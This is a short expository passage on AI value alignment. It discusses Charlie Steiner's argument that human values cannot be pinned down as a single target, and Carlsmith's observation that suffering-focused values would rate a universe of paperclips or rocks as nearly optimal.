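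The judging function may also be uncertain. Charlie Steiner argues that people have no single set of true values to discover. Inferring values from a person's behaviour requires choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times, and reasonable choices lead to different versions of v. If the optima of those versions are far apart, no u can come close to all of them, and demanding an exact match with v makes little sense. A future that scores fairly well on every reasonable version might be a better target than the optimum of any one of them.

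Carlsmith notes that people who care only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, since none of these suffers. The future that Yudkowsky calls worthless would be nearly the best possible for them, with a retained value close to 1 as measured by their v, even if the machine had been given none of their values.
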